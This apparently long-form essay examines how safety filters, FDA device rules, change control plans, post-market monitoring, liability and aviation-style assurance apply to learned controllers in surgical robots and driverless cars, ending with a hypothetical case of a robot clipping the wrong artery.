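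A car can usually respond to a problem by braking to a halt, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through cutting an artery leaves the patient bleeding. However, the robot moves slowly while a specialist watches, whereas the person supervising the car may be looking at a phone. Training on millions of clips did not prevent the traffic violations and poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA is investigating.

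Some companies keep readable rules alongside the network. In early 2026, Nvidia described a system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which a learned controller and a conventional rule-based one run in parallel, and a separate program decides which one the car follows. Engineers can inspect the rule-based fallback line by line, which they cannot do with the network.

### The safety filter

A safety filter is a simple, checkable program between the controller and the motors. It overrides the controller's action when that action would take the machine out of a defined safe region. Robodoc's check that the cutter stays inside a permitted volume is an early, related safeguard. Newer filters change the movement just enough to keep it safe and let the task continue.

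Engineers first write a function h(x) of the machine's state x, such as the position of the tool. They choose it so that h is positive where the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. For a tool near an artery, h can be the distance between them in millimetres. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast the distance is changing (it is negative when the tool approaches) and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. If some permitted action always exists, h is called a control barrier function.

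The rule allows a fast approach from far away and demands a slower one nearby. At the boundary, where h = 0, it allows no approach at all. A tool that obeys it always satisfies

h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt)

and the right-hand side gets smaller and smaller but never reaches zero, so the tool never touches the artery.

Usually many actions satisfy the rule. The filter picks the one closest to the network's proposal:

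minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_net is the velocity the network outputs and u is the velocity the robot carries out. If u_net is already safe, the filter does not change it.

If a tool is 5 mm from an artery and α = 2 per second, the distance may shrink by no more than 2 × 5 = 10 mm per second. If the network outputs a velocity of 8 mm/s towards the artery, the filter leaves it unchanged. If it outputs 15 mm/s towards the artery and 9 mm/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 10 mm/s and keeps the sideways speed. The limit falls as the tool gets closer, so after one second of approaching at the limit, the tool is 0.7 mm away and may approach at only 1.4 mm/s.

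If the measured distance may be wrong by 2 mm, the filter has to assume the worst case of 3 mm, which lowers the limit to 2 × 3 = 6 mm/s. It also has to stop the approach when the reading falls to 2 mm, so a surgeon who needs to work closer than that cannot use the robot there without a better measurement.

A well-designed filter also includes margins for the artery's movement and the motors' delay. If breathing pushes the artery towards the tool at 4 mm/s, the tool's limit drops from 10 mm/s to 6. The arms in the rabbit experiment took 85 milliseconds to begin reacting, during which a tool moving at 10 mm/s travels almost another millimetre.

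### Tests on a surgical robot

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, short for Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy, put such a filter around learned surgical controllers. Because they could not predict exactly how the robot would move in response to a command, they trained a small network to predict it and measured that network's largest error. They tightened the rule by a corresponding margin:

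predicted dh/dt − margin ≥ −αh

A second rule of the same form keeps the tool near positions that occur in the demonstrations, where the predictions are more reliable. Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there, provided the learned model's real error never exceeds the measured error. Larger errors than those measured may still occur.

In simulation, the robot had to pick up a needle or a piece of gauze with a forbidden zone in the workspace. These are the results for a cylindrical zone, with 60 runs for each combination:

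| Task and controller | Entered the zone, no filter | Entered the zone, with filter | Finished without entering, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle, reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Needle, imitation learning | 100% | 5% | 12% |
| Gauze, reinforcement learning | 72% | 0% | 68% |
| Gauze, imitation learning | 75% | 18% | 20% |

The filter helped every controller, but an 18% rate of entering the zone is hard to reconcile with a guarantee, so the assumptions behind the proof must have failed in some of those runs. A filter can also make a learned controller much less useful. The imitation controller finished the needle task 99% of the time when nothing kept it out of the zone, but with the filter on it finished without entering the zone only 12% of the time. The filter likely pushed the tool into positions the demonstrations did not cover, where the network's errors accumulated.

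Hu and colleagues also tested the reinforcement-learning controller on a real da Vinci research robot. The robot entered the forbidden zone in all 10 trials without the filter and in none of the 10 with it. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a simpler simulated test, raising α (which they call γ) from 5 to 25 roughly halved the average distance the robot kept from the zone.

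### Finding the artery

The forbidden zones in these tests were spheres and cylinders whose positions the researchers had entered in advance, so the robot did not have to find them. Inside a patient, an artery may lie under fat, move with each breath and shift when the surgeon pulls on the tissue around it. Hu and colleagues leave detecting forbidden zones from camera images to future work.

A filter can fail to protect an artery if its distance measurement is wrong. Suppose the reading is 5 mm, the allowance for error is 2 mm, and the true distance is 1 mm. The filter permits an approach at 6 mm/s, slowing as the reading falls. The tool reaches the artery in about a fifth of a second and the patient bleeds, even though the filter's arithmetic is correct. If a neural network supplies the reading, an engineer can check every line of the filter and still not know how often this will happen.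 That depends on how often the network misplaces an artery by more than the allowance. This question is narrower than whether the whole controller is safe, and researchers can test it on recorded operations without moving a robot.

Bone is easier because it is rigid and markers show where it is, so a bone mill with a learned controller could use a filter much as Robodoc uses its permitted volume. Like Robodoc, it would still depend on accurate registration, because a filter with a misplaced map protects the wrong region.

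### Limits on other actions

A distance rule cannot prevent every error in an operation. In a gallbladder removal, the robot has to touch the artery and cut it, so the artery cannot be a forbidden zone. The SRT-H project page shows a run in which the clip applier approached both tubes when it should have taken only one, before the upper network corrected it. A distance rule would have allowed this because the tool was supposed to reach both tubes during the operation.

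Written rules can guard against other errors. In the rabbit experiment, the electric current came on only if the network's signal passed a threshold, two requests came in a row, the instrument's jaws were closed, the system was armed, and the operator's interlock permitted it. Anyone can read and test these rules, and the jaws were closed in all 108 readings taken while the network was cutting. The rules prevent a burn from an open instrument but do not check whether it has closed on the right tissue.

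Force can also be limited. Liu and colleagues estimate the pulling force with a network trained in simulation, and their controller counts excessive force against a movement when choosing what to do. This discourages too strong a pull without forbidding it, whereas Robodoc measures the force and stops if it is too high. A stroke robot would need some limit on force, because its catheter touches the artery wall for much of the way and a minimum distance from the wall would make no sense.

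Such limits can also apply to people. Yee and colleagues set the system to abort if an instrument strained more than 5 mm from its entry point. This deviation stayed within 0.84 mm while the network was in control, and every reading above 5 mm that day occurred while a person was steering the robot.

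## Do the existing arrangements carry over to learned controllers?

A company that wanted to sell a learned controller for cutting tissue in patients would apply to the same FDA, under the same device classes, as the maker of a bone mill. People who think the present arrangements would cope seldom write out their whole argument. It has five premises:

1. The task has clear limits, so tests before sale can cover it.
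2. Hospitals use the same controller that the maker tested.
3. The supervisor can see the controller's errors and has time to stop them.
4. Past failures predict future ones, and repairing one fault does not create another.
5. After an injury, someone can show that the machine had a defect and who was responsible for it.

Permission, supervision, reports of harm and lawsuits should work for learned controllers as they do for programmed ones if all five premises hold. Some of the premises were already doubtful for programmed machines. A surgeon cannot see a registration error, and two trained crews did not work out in time what MCAS was doing. A failed premise should therefore count against learned controllers only if learning makes the failure worse.

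### Tests that cover the task

A bone mill has a narrow task and takes in little information, mainly the marker positions, the force on the cutter and the plan. A learned controller can have an equally narrow task, such as putting three clips on a duct, but it works from camera images of living tissue, which look different in every patient.

How much a test can cover depends more on the size of the input than on whether the controller is learned. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University studied a set of small neural networks that calculated which way an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another. Each network took in only five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so the researchers could prove statements about every possible encounter. For instance, they could prove that a network would never report the way clear when another aircraft was close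 ahead and approaching. They also found an encounter in which one network broke a rule. Nobody can do this for a surgical camera, because an image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers and somebody would first have to define in terms of pixels what counts as an artery. Engineers use a network for this task because they can't write that definition themselves.

The FDA has met the same problem with software that converses with patients. Its discussion paper of August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's definition of generative AI, which is roughly a model that imitates the structure of its input data to produce new content such as text, images or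 video. A network that imitates a surgeon's movements comes close to that definition, but the FDA was writing about chatbots and report-writing software, not robots. According to MedTech Dive, the agency is considering a new approach because generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

The paper's two risk axes are how independently a function acts and how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the four steps of the first axis as giving information, directing someone to act, acting while a health professional supervises, and acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's own examples. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than software that orders clot-dissolving treatment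 for a stroke by itself. Software that only advises whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department still ranks high, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the risk. A supervised robot that clips arteries would be on the third step of the first axis and near the severe end of the second.

The FDA is considering a way to gather evidence before sale that it calls competency assessment, modelled on the training of doctors. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgement on only a sample of cases, and senior colleagues then watch the doctor work. For a device, the equivalent of the exam is benchmarking, in which the maker runs the finished product through large sets of standard cases without patients. The paper lists ten things to test, and several would suit a robot, including whether the results hold up when a case is repeated in a slightly different form, whether the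 system is unsure when it should be, and whether it stops for a person's approval before doing something irreversible.

The next step is clinical confirmation, the equivalent of supervised practice. A maker could run the device on past patients' data, or on live cases without anyone seeing its output, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. The maker could also test the device with actors as patients, have clinicians judge how it handles real cases, or run a prospective study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study.

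These methods suit robots less well than chatbots. A chatbot's reply to a recorded question is what the patient would have received, so a recording tests it fairly. A robot's movement changes what the camera sees next, and shadow deployment doesn't test how a controller responds to the results of its own movements, because the surgeon is holding the instruments. In Yee and colleagues' rabbit project, networks that were better at predicting recorded movements were far more dangerous when they moved a simulated robot themselves. A surgical controller would have to operate in simulators, on removed organs and on animals before anyone trusted it with a patient.

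Passing a set of tests also tells us less about how a network will handle untested cases than it does for a doctor. An examiner who hears a medical student give ten sensible answers about bleeding can assume that the student would not do something absurd in the eleventh case, because people who know that much also share a good deal of common sense. We cannot assume that a network has the same common sense.

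The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts the two axes as a guide to how much evidence a maker should produce, but opposes using them as a new way to assign classes. It warns that sharp lines on the grid would tempt makers to design around the lines instead of the risk. It also objects that the word "competency" suggests a general, human-like ability, and asks the FDA to test defined tasks instead. The American Hospital Association raised a different concern in an earlier consultation, telling the agency that device rules do not yet fully account for bias, invented outputs and performance that drifts over time (AHA, 2025).

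Lenz, who advises device companies, thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are ordinary device testing under new names. Lenz's more serious complaint is that the FDA does not explain how a maker should write the requirements that would determine the pass mark. That gap would be worse for a surgical robot. An engineer can fully test a requirement such as "keep the cutter within 3 mm of the planned volume", but can test "recognise the artery" only on a sample of cases. Tests can therefore cover a learned bone mill inside a fixed safe volume about as well as they cover Robodoc. For soft tissue, they can estimate how often the controller will fail on patients like those in the sample, but not which patients it will fail on.

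### Locked controllers and planned changes

A locked controller behaves the same way until its maker changes it, while an adaptive controller keeps learning during use and may behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday. The FDA used to stress this distinction but did not mention it in the August paper (Mondaq, *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, 2026).

Learned devices have so far been locked, meaning that they do not keep learning during use. As of November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that learns continuously, according to Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate. Hospitals therefore use the controller that the maker tested. But makers want to improve a network as new data arrive, and under the ordinary rules a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission.

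The FDA lets a maker get permission for future updates together with the device, through a "predetermined change control plan", or change plan. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. In guidance completed in December 2024, the agency asks for a plan in three parts. The maker first describes each change it expects to make, such as retraining the network on images from a new camera. It then sets out a protocol that covers where the new data will come from, how the retraining will work, which tests the new version must pass and with what scores, and how users will learn of the update. Finally, it assesses the risks and benefits of each change alone and of all the changes together. If an update meets the protocol, the maker can release it without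 another review.

One of the first change plans came with Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in February 2020. The plan allowed the maker to keep improving the software, which uses machine learning to tell a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe until the picture of the heart is good enough for a cardiologist to read. In one of the supporting studies, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise took the images and five cardiologists judged them. The product suits a change plan because cardiologists can easily score the images and a nurse holds the probe throughout.

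Change plans would help less with a controller that cuts. A maker can plan only for changes it can describe and test in advance, so a plan usually doesn't cover repairs to unforeseen faults, which surgeons would want most urgently. The changes must also preserve the device's intended use, so a maker almost certainly could not use a plan to move from continuous to occasional supervision. Nor does a plan bind the supplier of a general-purpose network that the maker has built on. The FDA asked in August how makers should detect a supplier's changes to such a network, and Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, has suggested rerunning a fixed test every night.

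Repeated testing on the same cases also makes a test less reliable. Suppose an update that makes the controller worse has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a maker tries 20 such updates on the same cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). To avoid this, the maker needs fresh cases, which for surgery means new patients or new organs. Congress did block one way for errors to build up, by letting rivals use as a predicate only the version that the FDA authorised, without the changes made under the plan.

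Congress may loosen the rules further. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. Rolling review would suit frequent updates better than a new submission for each one and, unlike a change plan, would keep a reviewer involved.

Conditions in a hospital can differ from those in the laboratory even if the controller never changes. The network failed to recognise the phases of the rabbit operation because the camera's images had changed, although the network itself was the same. For a learned controller, "the controller tested" therefore has to include the camera, the lighting and the instruments.

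### Errors that a surgeon can see coming

Surgeons who use a bone mill know that it cannot detect soft tissue, so they know where to look. A learned controller has no comparable list of known limitations. It may handle a hundred gallbladders well and then treat a fold of fat as a duct, and its movements may be just as smooth as before. SRT-H moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon. People take hesitation in a human trainee as a warning, but a network that moves smoothly in the wrong place doesn't give them that warning.

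Updates make this worse. In a 2019 study of people who took advice from a computer, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate version of the software can lower the performance of person and machine together. The users had learned when the old version was likely to be wrong, and the new version was wrong in different cases. A surgeon whose robot is updated every few months has to relearn its weak points each time, and usually no one can tell the surgeon what they are.

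This objection has good replies. A maker can add the signals of uncertainty that the network lacks, for example by comparing two predictions of the same movement, as Su and colleagues did, and stopping the robot when the predictions differ. SRT-H describes its next step in words before it acts, which no bone mill does. And a surgical robot can wait for approval with little harm, unlike a car on a motorway. So the supervision of a learned surgical robot could turn out better than a driver's supervision of a much simpler machine.

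But makers have to add these features, and regulators have hardly begun to require them. Singer (2026), in *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, summarises a commentary in *JAMA Surgery* that criticises both American and European rules for not defining "human oversight" in an operating room, where surgeons must decide in seconds. Khanna and colleagues want surgeons to train in recognising a robot's errors and taking over, and want each team to be able to finish the operation by hand. They also worry that surgeons who mainly watch will lose that skill. That worry applies to every autonomous surgical robot, but it is more serious for soft tissue, because finishing a half-done gallbladder removal is harder than finishing a bone cut with a saw.

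### The reset problem

Since tests before sale cannot cover everything, the FDA asked in August whether it should accept more uncertainty at that stage in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with both the studies and the monitoring, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale covers one version in one group of patients, and that only monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Lenz reports that the agency has offered other device makers similar bargains on paper but has been reluctant to make them in practice. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but said the standards for it are still too loose. The trade group AdvaMed argued in an earlier consultation, also reported by MedTech Dive, that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" and that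 extra requirements could do harm. CTA, which represents consumer technology companies, conceded that there are few established protocols for who should monitor these tools or how.

Monitoring protects the next patient only if one version's record is evidence about the next version. Suppose a driverless car's software covers 50 million miles without a death. By the 3/n rule, that record shows only that its death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers in the United States is about 1.09, so the software could have been more than five times as deadly as they are. If the company then replaces the software, the new version's record starts from zero. Waymo's fleet would need about two years on a single version to show a death rate no higher than the human one, and no company goes that long without changing its software.

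Strictly applied, the reset would mean that nobody ever learns whether these cars are less deadly than people, and this overstates the problem because successive versions have a lot in common. A regulator can give the old miles partial credit. Suppose the new version is at most k times as deadly as the old one. If neither version has had a death, the 95% upper bound on the new version's rate is

3 ÷ (new miles + old miles/k)

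With 200 million miles on the old version and 50 million on the new one, the bound depends heavily on k:

| How much worse the new version could be | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| No worse (k = 1) | 1.2 |
| Twice as deadly (k = 2) | 2.0 |
| Four times as deadly (k = 4) | 3.0 |
| No limit known | 6.0 |

Engineers have to estimate k from something other than deaths. They can replay recorded near misses through both versions, compare how often each brakes too late, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern. That assumption is easier to defend for programmed controllers, because an engineer who edits one rule leaves the others as they were and can list the parts of the program that use it. Retraining changes many of a network's parameters at once, and the network can lose an ability that nobody meant to change, which researchers call forgetting. Running the new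 version on old test cases will catch such a loss only if one of those cases tests the lost ability.

Ordinary software can also break when people repair it. The FDA traced the misplaced curette tip in the TruDi system to a change in the software's design. Learned controllers differ from ordinary software in degree here, and the difference matters most for rare harms.

For more common harms, rebuilding the safety record after a reset takes much less time. Surgeons seriously injure a bile duct in very roughly three of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. To show that a new version is no worse, a maker would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury, which a robot in wide use could reach in weeks. Each version of a surgical controller could be judged on its own record if hospitals recorded every injury, but many injuries now go unreported.

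### Finding the defect

In a lawsuit over a programmed machine, an expert may be able to point to the faulty rule, such as MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, but no expert can do that with a network. Mondaq adds that when a device uses another company's general-purpose model, errors become hard to attribute to the device itself. An injured patient could face a surgeon, a robot maker, a company that supplied the network and whoever recorded the training data, each with a reason to blame the others.

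However, courts may not need to understand how the controller works. The risk-utility test depends on alternative designs, and a jury can understand that a maker left out a pause before cutting, or excluded unusual anatomy from its training data without warning anyone. Europe's new rule letting courts presume a defect in technically complex cases would also help claimants.

A learned controller has one advantage over a surgeon's memory of an operation as evidence, because an expert can rerun it. If the robot has stored its camera images, the controller's exact version and any random numbers it used, the expert can run the same moment again and see whether the controller makes the same movement. The expert can also change one thing, such as the brightness of the image, and see whether the error disappears. This works only if the maker keeps the evidence and hands it over, which the Miami plaintiffs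 could not count on.

### What aviation regulators ask

Aviation had to face this question early because its software rules are so explicit. Under DO-178C, engineers must trace every piece of code to a requirement, but they cannot do this for the weights in a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore published a concept paper in March 2024 that set out an approach called learning assurance, which moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training.

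An applicant has to define the operating conditions as measurable ranges, for example of visibility or distance to the runway, and show that the training and test data cover those ranges. It has to keep the test data separate from the training data and estimate how much worse the network will do on unseen inputs. It must also check that the network still behaves properly after engineers compress it to fit the aircraft's computer. In flight, another part of the system should watch for inputs outside the defined ranges, and the aircraft should record enough for investigators to reconstruct what happened.

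EASA limited this to systems that assist people or work alongside them, and to networks that stop learning before they enter service. It left more autonomous systems for later, and in November 2025 it proposed turning the approach into formal specifications. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 AI roadmap similarly distinguished "learned" systems, which are fixed, from "learning" ones, which keep changing. The agency recommended starting with uses where a failure would matter least.

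Aviation regulators require the controller to stay fixed, and they are cautious about how much a test can cover. The requirement that would transfer best to surgery is that the maker define the operating conditions in numbers and detect when the machine has left them. It would also be the hardest to meet, because engineers can measure visibility in metres but nobody has an agreed measure of how unusual a patient's anatomy is.

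### Who should decide

The strongest case for keeping existing device law is that it never required anyone to understand how a product works. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials show that they help. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed told the FDA the agency's present powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the routes to market updated. Defenders of existing law can point to UpDoc, an AI system for following up patients between visits. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared it in December 2025, and that it combines a language model, which holds the conversation, with a fixed protocol. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not authorised any generative-AI device, so the department and Innolitics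 evidently count such devices differently. The surgical equivalent would be a network that recognises tissue while written rules control the movement.

On this position, all five premises hold as long as the task stays narrow and the controller stays locked. The position is persuasive for a learned bone mill, but the law does little to keep a task narrow after the first clearance. Intuitive widened the uses of the da Vinci SP one clearance at a time, and a maker of learned controllers would have the same commercial reasons to do so.

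In *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (King's College London, 2026), researchers at the college and their co-authors argue that approving a fixed design works poorly for systems that change after sale. They want reforms to licensing, device classes, monitoring after sale and compliance standards, with the surgeon remaining the chief decision-maker. Several of the same researchers, writing with Khanna in 2025, suggested that more autonomous robots should perhaps go into Class III, and called for common performance measures and clear rules for reporting robot failures. They also doubt that anyone could say who was responsible for an autonomous robot's error.

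Their argument is stronger on monitoring than on device classification. Robots that learn during use are not yet on sale, but change plans already allow a device to differ from the one reviewers saw. Putting a robot in Class III because of its autonomy would give patients better trials but weaker legal claims. It would also tie the class to an autonomy scale that measures risk poorly.

Others would license the system as if it were a practitioner. Innolitics lists a 2026 *JAMA* licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel among the papers that the FDA cites for its competency approach. The best argument for a licence is that medicine has long managed without the first two premises. A doctor's work has no fixed limits and doctors change with experience, so the profession relies on exams, supervised practice, periodic checks and the power to suspend. Utah's acne scheme already has much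 of this. A licence would add to the present system, because an FDA clearance does not expire and has no supervised first year.

The analogy with surgeons is limited because many hospitals can use the same robot. A faulty update reaches all of them, possibly on the same night, whereas a careless surgeon harms only their own patients. A thousand identical robots also build up a record a thousand times faster than one surgeon does. Both facts suggest licensing each version and limiting how many hospitals can use it at first. But a licence still depends on past performance predicting future performance, so the reset problem recurs with every update.

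Singer, a surgeon at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks neither the FDA nor surgeons should be the gatekeeper, arguing that central gatekeepers slow innovation, protect established companies and leave it unclear who is accountable. Singer would instead hold makers responsible for defects in what they design, train and update, and clinicians for the decisions they actually control. Makers would have to disclose failures publicly, independent organisations would rate the machines, and patients would choose.

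This position doesn't need the premise about testing before sale, but it depends heavily on patient choice and liability. Patients can choose well only if the record is informative, and liability deters only if somebody can prove the defect. Both are weak points today, because expert witnesses are expensive and settlements are often secret. "Liability should follow control" is a sensible rule for a surgeon who steers the instruments, but it gives no clear answer for one who watched a machine for two minutes and could, in principle, have stopped it. Singer is right that the gap in liability needs filling no matter who regulates the robots, and much of the disclosure Singer asks for would also help the FDA.

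The FDA's plans are closest to the position that defends existing law. Its digital health director, Rick Abramson, has said that the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and the agency expects to keep its risk-based approach. That guidance will be about generative AI, and the draft guidance on surgical robots excludes autonomous ones, so neither might cover a learned surgical controller.

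### A clip on the wrong artery

Suppose a controller like SRT-H is used to remove patients' gallbladders while a surgeon watches. In one patient, the artery to the right half of the liver loops up close to the gallbladder, a well-known variation. The controller misidentifies it as the small artery it is supposed to clip. The surgeon watches the clips close and does not object. The robot cuts the artery, and part of the liver loses its blood supply.

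The maker's label will probably limit the robot to patients with ordinary anatomy. That formally keeps the task narrow, but nobody knew this patient's anatomy until the tissue was open, and the surgeon had to recognise it. The trial will not have settled how safely the robot treats such patients either. If one patient in 20 has such a loop (an invented figure), a trial of 200 patients includes about ten of them. Even if the robot succeeded in all ten, that would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

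Suppose also that the maker had retrained the network two months earlier, under its change plan, to work with a new kind of clip. The update passed its tests, and the average score went up. The maker would know whether the network had become worse at recognising looped arteries only if the plan required a separate score for unusual anatomy. The FDA could insist on that, much as Utah made Doctronic's software qualify separately for each group of drugs.

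The surgeon had perhaps two seconds while the first clip closed, too little time to begin thinking about which artery it was. But a surgeon can usually remove a clip, so there was still time to correct the mistake until the cut. A compulsory pause before the cut would have given the surgeon as long as necessary. It might still have failed, because a person can misidentify the same loop that the network misidentified, and the network's choice would have been on the screen. Surgeons already have a better safeguard, the critical view of safety. Before clipping anything, they clear away tissue until they can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. If the surgeon had to confirm that view before the robot proposed a target, the check would be independent of the robot's choice.

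Afterwards, the surgeon may well blame the injury on difficult anatomy, in which case no report will mention the controller. If the hospital does tell the maker, the maker can retrain the network on looped arteries. It then has to show that the retrained network performs no worse on the other 19 patients out of 20, and the count of operations without incident starts again.

If the patient sues, the surgeon will say that the robot chose the artery, and the maker will say that the surgeon saw the same images and had the final say. Stored data could settle much of this dispute. An expert could run the images through the software version in use that day and the version it replaced. If the older version pauses or picks the right artery, the patient has strong evidence that the update introduced a defect. If both versions choose the wrong one, the expert would look to the training data, the label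 and the missing pause. If the hospital's system overwrote the images after a week, the patient would be in Roland Mracek's position, unable to show how the robot went wrong even though everybody agrees that it did. The FDA could prevent that with a modest special control requiring makers to keep every version they release and the recordings of any operation that ends in an injury.
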